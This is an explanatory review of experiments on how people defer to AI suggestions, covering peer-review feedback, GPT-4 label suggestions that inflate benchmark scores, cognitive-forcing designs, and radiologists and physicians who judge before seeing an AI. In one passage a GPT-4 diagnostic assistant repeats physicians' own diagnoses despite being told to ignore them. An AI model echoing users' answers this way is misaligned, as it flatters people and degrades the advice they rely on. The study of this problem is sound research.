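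Reviewers received the feedback about an hour after submitting their reviews, so they had already formed a judgment. They could revise the review or ignore the feedback. Reviewers revised 26.6% of the 18,946 reviews that received feedback, compared with 9.4% of reviews in the control group.

The 17-percentage-point difference slightly overstates the strength of the randomized evidence. The 26.6% excludes selected reviews that received no feedback, most of which the AI judged didn't need any. Even if reviewers revised none of those, the revision rate for all selected reviews would be 22.4%, still 13 points above the control group, so the feedback clearly caused many revisions.

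Reviewers adopted 12,222 of the AI's suggestions. The average review received three or four suggestions, which implies that reviewers adopted roughly one in five or six overall. Those who revised their reviews adopted an average of 2.4, most of the suggestions they received. Reviewers didn't necessarily reject the other suggestions on their merits, because a busy reviewer could ignore the feedback without reading it. The default was the reverse in PyEvalAI, where the AI's score stood unless a tutor changed it.

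The revisions added an average of 80 words. Researchers who didn't know which version was which judged the revised reviews clearer and more informative than the originals. This is evidence of better explanations, but it doesn't show that the reviewers judged the papers more accurately.

The revision rate also doesn't measure how often reviewers changed their scores, because Thakkar and colleagues ignored very small edits, including those that changed only a score. They found separately that reviewers who had received feedback were more likely to change their scores after the papers' authors responded to the reviews. The AI didn't propose scores, so any influence on them was indirect. Thakkar and colleagues think the feedback made reviewers more engaged, since these reviewers and the papers' authors also wrote longer replies to each other.

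## Annotators given suggested labels, and people asked to judge first

When GPT-4 suggested labels for excerpts from conversations, the majority of annotators endorsed more than 80% of its labels. In a group that saw no suggestions, the majority chose 40% of the same labels. A common proposal for reducing this influence is to have people record their own verdict before they see the AI's. In the two main experiments on this, people accepted wrong advice less often, but they also seem to have accepted correct advice less often, and they were no more accurate overall.

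### Labels with no agreed right answer

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, ran a preregistered experiment with 410 online annotators. The main task used 200 excerpts from group conversations in New York about COVID-19 and vaccination. Annotators chose from 20 labels, such as "Family & Friends" for a speaker whose relatives had influenced a health decision. People often disagreed about these labels even without AI, so no single set of answers could be treated as correct.

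One group saw no suggestions. Another saw a list headed "Suggested tags", and a third saw the same list headed "Suggested tags from AI". For a fourth group, the software highlighted GPT-4's labels in the form itself. Five people labeled each excerpt.

| Annotators (out of five) who chose the label | Share of GPT-4's labels, no suggestions | Share of GPT-4's labels, with suggestions |
|---|---|---|
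| At least three | 40% | 81–87% |
| At least four | 24% | 56–65% |
| All five | 8% | 28–38% |

Schroeder and colleagues don't report how often individuals took a suggestion, but the table implies that the average annotator accepted between 65% and 78% of GPT-4's labels after seeing them, and so rejected between 22% and 35%. Unassisted annotators chose the same labels between 30% and 54% of the time.

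Some of the increase may not be deference. With 20 labels to consider, people can easily overlook one that fits, and a suggestion may remind them of it. The annotators didn't record an answer before seeing the suggestions, so we can't tell reminders from copying. They did about as well on comprehension checks with suggestions as without, but the checks used excerpts that nearly everyone labeled the same way, so they don't show what people did when they were unsure.

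Annotators took longer with GPT-4's suggestions, averaging 66 to 79 seconds per excerpt compared with 54 seconds without them, although they spent some of the extra time answering a question about how helpful the suggestions were. Those who saw suggestions reported more confidence in their answers and a better understanding of the task.

### How copied labels inflate a model's score

Researchers often treat the majority's labels as the right answers and use them to test AI models. Schroeder and colleagues did this with GPT-4, using the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of the model's labels that are right with the share of the right labels it finds. The same GPT-4 labels scored 0.47 against unassisted annotators and 0.79 against annotators who had seen its suggestions. For Llama 3.1, an open-weight model from Meta, the scores were 0.44 and 0.79, again with the model's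 labels unchanged.

In an invented example, annotators decide whether each of ten excerpts expresses mistrust of vaccines. Without help, their majority verdict matches Model A's on six excerpts, so Model A's measured accuracy is 60%. A new group labels the same excerpts after seeing Model A's answers, and accepts the model's answer on three of the four excerpts where the first group disagreed. The new answer key matches Model A on nine excerpts, so the model's measured accuracy rises to 90%.

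Copied labels can also make a better model look worse. Suppose Model B matched the first group on eight excerpts, including all four that Model A had missed. The new key reverses three of those four answers, so Model B's score falls from 80% to 50%, and a company that relied on the new key would pick Model A.

If the suggestions reminded people of labels they had overlooked, the new key might be better than the old one, and Model A would deserve some of its higher score, but we can't tell from the score alone. Schroeder and colleagues acknowledge that careful researchers wouldn't test a model on labels it had influenced, but they expect this to become more common as teams have people approve an AI's labels instead of writing their own. The tutors' corrected marks in the study by Wandel and colleagues would be similarly biased if used to test the AI that drafted them.

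For the same reason, agreement among annotators becomes misleading, though researchers usually take it as a sign that labels are reliable. The suggested labels can also change what a study concludes. Unassisted annotators found four excerpts in which someone based a health decision on data, while annotators who saw GPT-4's list found 19.

### Making people think before they accept

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three designs meant to stop people from automatically accepting an AI's suggestion. The 199 online participants looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates, and chose a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavor. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in 75% of the meals.

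Buçinca and colleagues compared three "cognitive forcing" designs with working without AI and with seeing the AI's suggestion and an explanation immediately. In the first design, people made their own choice, then saw the AI's suggestion and could change their answer. In the second, they had to wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, and in the third they saw it only if they clicked a button.

| Picking the high-carbohydrate ingredient | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Forcing designs |
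|---|---|---|---|
| Right, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right, where the AI was right (derived) | about 40% | about 72% | about 67% |
| Right, where the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Adopted the AI's wrong suggestion | – | 64% | 48% |

The forcing designs seem to have improved people's judgment on the meals the AI got wrong. People rejected more of its wrong suggestions, and nearly all of the extra rejections led to the right ingredient. The share of answers that were other wrong ingredients hardly changed (27% and 26%), though it would have risen if people had merely become more suspicious.

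Even so, people did much worse on these meals than people without AI. Their overall accuracy didn't improve either, probably because they also rejected some correct suggestions. The AI was right three times as often as it was wrong, so a loss of about five points where it was right canceled out most of the 19-point gain where it was wrong.

The published results combine the three forcing designs, which didn't differ significantly from one another. The experiment therefore doesn't show that recording a first judgment works better than waiting 30 seconds.

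Buçinca and colleagues also divided participants by how much they enjoyed demanding thinking. On meals the AI got wrong, the forcing designs raised accuracy at finding the right ingredient from 8% to 29% for those who enjoyed it more and from 9% to 26% for the rest. On the full task, which included choosing the best replacement, only the first group improved significantly. The researchers warn that such designs could widen the gap between people who like to think hard and people who don't. However, they tested the groups separately, and a significant result in only one is weak evidence that the groups differ.

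People found the forcing designs more complex than designs that showed the suggestion immediately. Those who enjoyed demanding thinking also trusted the forcing designs less and were less keen to use them, even though they benefited at least as much as anyone. Across all the designs, people tended to perform best when the AI was wrong if they were using the systems they liked and trusted least. A company that chose an interface by asking users which they preferred could easily pick one that made users worse at catching errors.

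### Radiologists who committed to a diagnosis

*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) tested the first-judgment design with 19 veterinary radiologists. Each examined 40 X-rays of dogs and decided whether each of 33 possible findings was present. Eleven saw the AI's verdicts along with the X-ray. The other eight recorded provisional verdicts before seeing the AI's, and could then revise them. The answer key was the majority verdict of 10 to 13 radiologists who had labeled the same X-rays earlier, and the AI matched it 94% of the time.

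| | Saw the AI immediately | Judged first |
|---|---|---|
| Final verdicts that differed from the AI's | 9% | 11% |
| Accuracy, all findings | 91% | 90% |
| Accuracy on clearer findings, AI right | 96% | 94% |
| Accuracy on clearer findings, AI wrong | 62% | 66% |
| X-rays for which they found the AI useful | 36% | 17% |
| Median time per X-ray | 139 seconds | 152 seconds |

The "clearer findings" are those on which the lead radiologist expected experts to disagree least. On these findings, radiologists who judged first agreed with the AI less often, whether the AI was right or wrong. At these rates, judging first would raise accuracy only if the AI were right less than about two thirds of the time. This threshold is very rough because the differences are small and come from few people.

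People who judged first overrode the AI more often, but the overall accuracy figures imply that only about a third of overrides were correct in either group. Some of the overrides counted as mistaken may be reasonable differences of opinion, because the researchers deliberately chose X-rays on which experts had disagreed.

The order mattered mainly for less urgent findings. When the AI reported one of these, radiologists agreed with it 76% of the time if they saw its answer immediately, compared with 65% if they judged first. For findings that required immediate care, the figures were 67% and 65%. The radiologists may have examined the X-ray more carefully when an animal's life could depend on the answer, and so been less influenced by the AI.

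Radiologists who judged first didn't take significantly longer, perhaps because they spent little time on the AI's verdicts. They were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion when they had found something the AI hadn't reported (6% of such findings, compared with 11%). This could be a drawback of judging first, since an AI's disagreement can be a good reason to ask someone else even if it doesn't change the radiologist's mind.

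### When a first answer gets in the way

Recording a provisional diagnosis may reduce deference, and it also lets researchers see when people change their minds, as recording beliefs before AI debates did. The radiologists who judged first ended up agreeing with the AI on 89% of findings, but they changed only 70 of their 10,560 provisional verdicts, 65 of them to match the AI.

The same data support the concern that people stick to a first answer even against good advice. The radiologists revised only 5% of their verdicts that initially differed from the AI's, although the AI was more accurate than they were. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that reopening a finished diagnosis takes effort and feels like an interruption. They also cite research showing that people tend to regret reversing a decision, even when the reversal improves the outcome.

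If recording an answer makes people reluctant to change it, experiments in which people answer before seeing the AI's answer will underestimate deference in ordinary use, where nobody asks them to answer first. This reluctance may partly explain why people in the datasets that Berger and colleagues reanalyzed so rarely adopted the AI's answer when it was right and they were wrong.

*Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (2026) proposes that accountants record a conclusion, their main evidence and their confidence before seeing a language model's output. It leaves open whether this would reduce harmful reliance or make people more attached to a wrong answer.

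### Tests with language models

In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), Everett, Bunning and colleagues gave 70 physicians written medical cases and a version of GPT-4 set up for joint diagnosis. Some physicians saw the AI's analysis first. Others answered first, pasted their answers into the chat, and then saw the AI's analysis and a comparison of the two.

Physicians who saw the AI first scored 85% on average, compared with 82% for those who answered first, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Both groups did better than physicians without AI (75%), and the AI alone scored 87%. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most for treatment, physicians who saw the AI first scored 8.9 points higher than those who answered first, a statistically significant difference.

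The physicians who answered first changed their answers more readily than the radiologists had. After they saw the AI's analysis, their scores for the diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. The AI could help them more because it outscored unassisted physicians by 12 points, and the comparison showed where they disagreed with it.

The AI's advice may have been worse when physicians answered first, because it had seen their answers and often repeated them, even though the researchers had told it to ignore them. In a sample of 29 cases from each group, the AI's list included all three of the physician's initial diagnoses in 48% of cases when it had seen them, compared with 3% when it hadn't. Worse advice could explain why these physicians did worse on the diagnosis and next steps, even if they were willing to change their minds. A better design would also hide the person's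 answer from the AI until it had given its own.

Everett and colleagues don't separate the cases where the AI was wrong, so their trial can't show whether answering first protected physicians from bad advice. *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026) also compares the two orders. Doctors were more accurate than the unassisted baseline both when they diagnosed first and when they used the AI throughout. But the doctors in the first group were all junior specialists and the second group included residents, so the order wasn't the only difference.

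*AI Watchdog* (2026) describes an experiment on judging psychiatric patients' risk of violence (n = 373) in which three forcing designs didn't reduce the bias from an AI's recommendations. The designs were particularly ineffective for people who don't enjoy demanding thinking, which fits the concern Buçinca and colleagues raised.

*Supporting Researcher Control in AI-Assisted Social Media Analysis* (Wang, Karwankar and colleagues, 2026) had 18 people use a tool that required them to label social media posts themselves before asking a GPT model for its labels. Novices' labels tended to be closer to the AI's than experienced researchers' were. Judging first may therefore protect people less from the AI's influence when they have little confidence in their own judgment, although the sample was small and the study didn't measure accuracy.

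*DOCUEVAL* (Zhang, Lu and Zhu, 2025) describes a system for evaluating documents such as research papers and grant proposals. Reviewers must finish their own evaluation before they can see the AI's. The system then shows the two side by side, highlights the differences, and supplies the passages and guidelines behind each of the AI's judgments. This could discourage people from clinging to their first answer, because it points them to the disagreements and gives them evidence to check. Zhang and colleagues demonstrated the system on one research paper but didn't test whether it improved reviewers' decisions.

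Having people complete a full evaluation first also loses much of the time an AI could save, which matters to an organization with thousands of proposals to read. Buçinca and colleagues suggest using forcing designs only in the few cases where they are likely to improve the decision substantially, taking into account how uncertain the AI is and how the person tends to respond.
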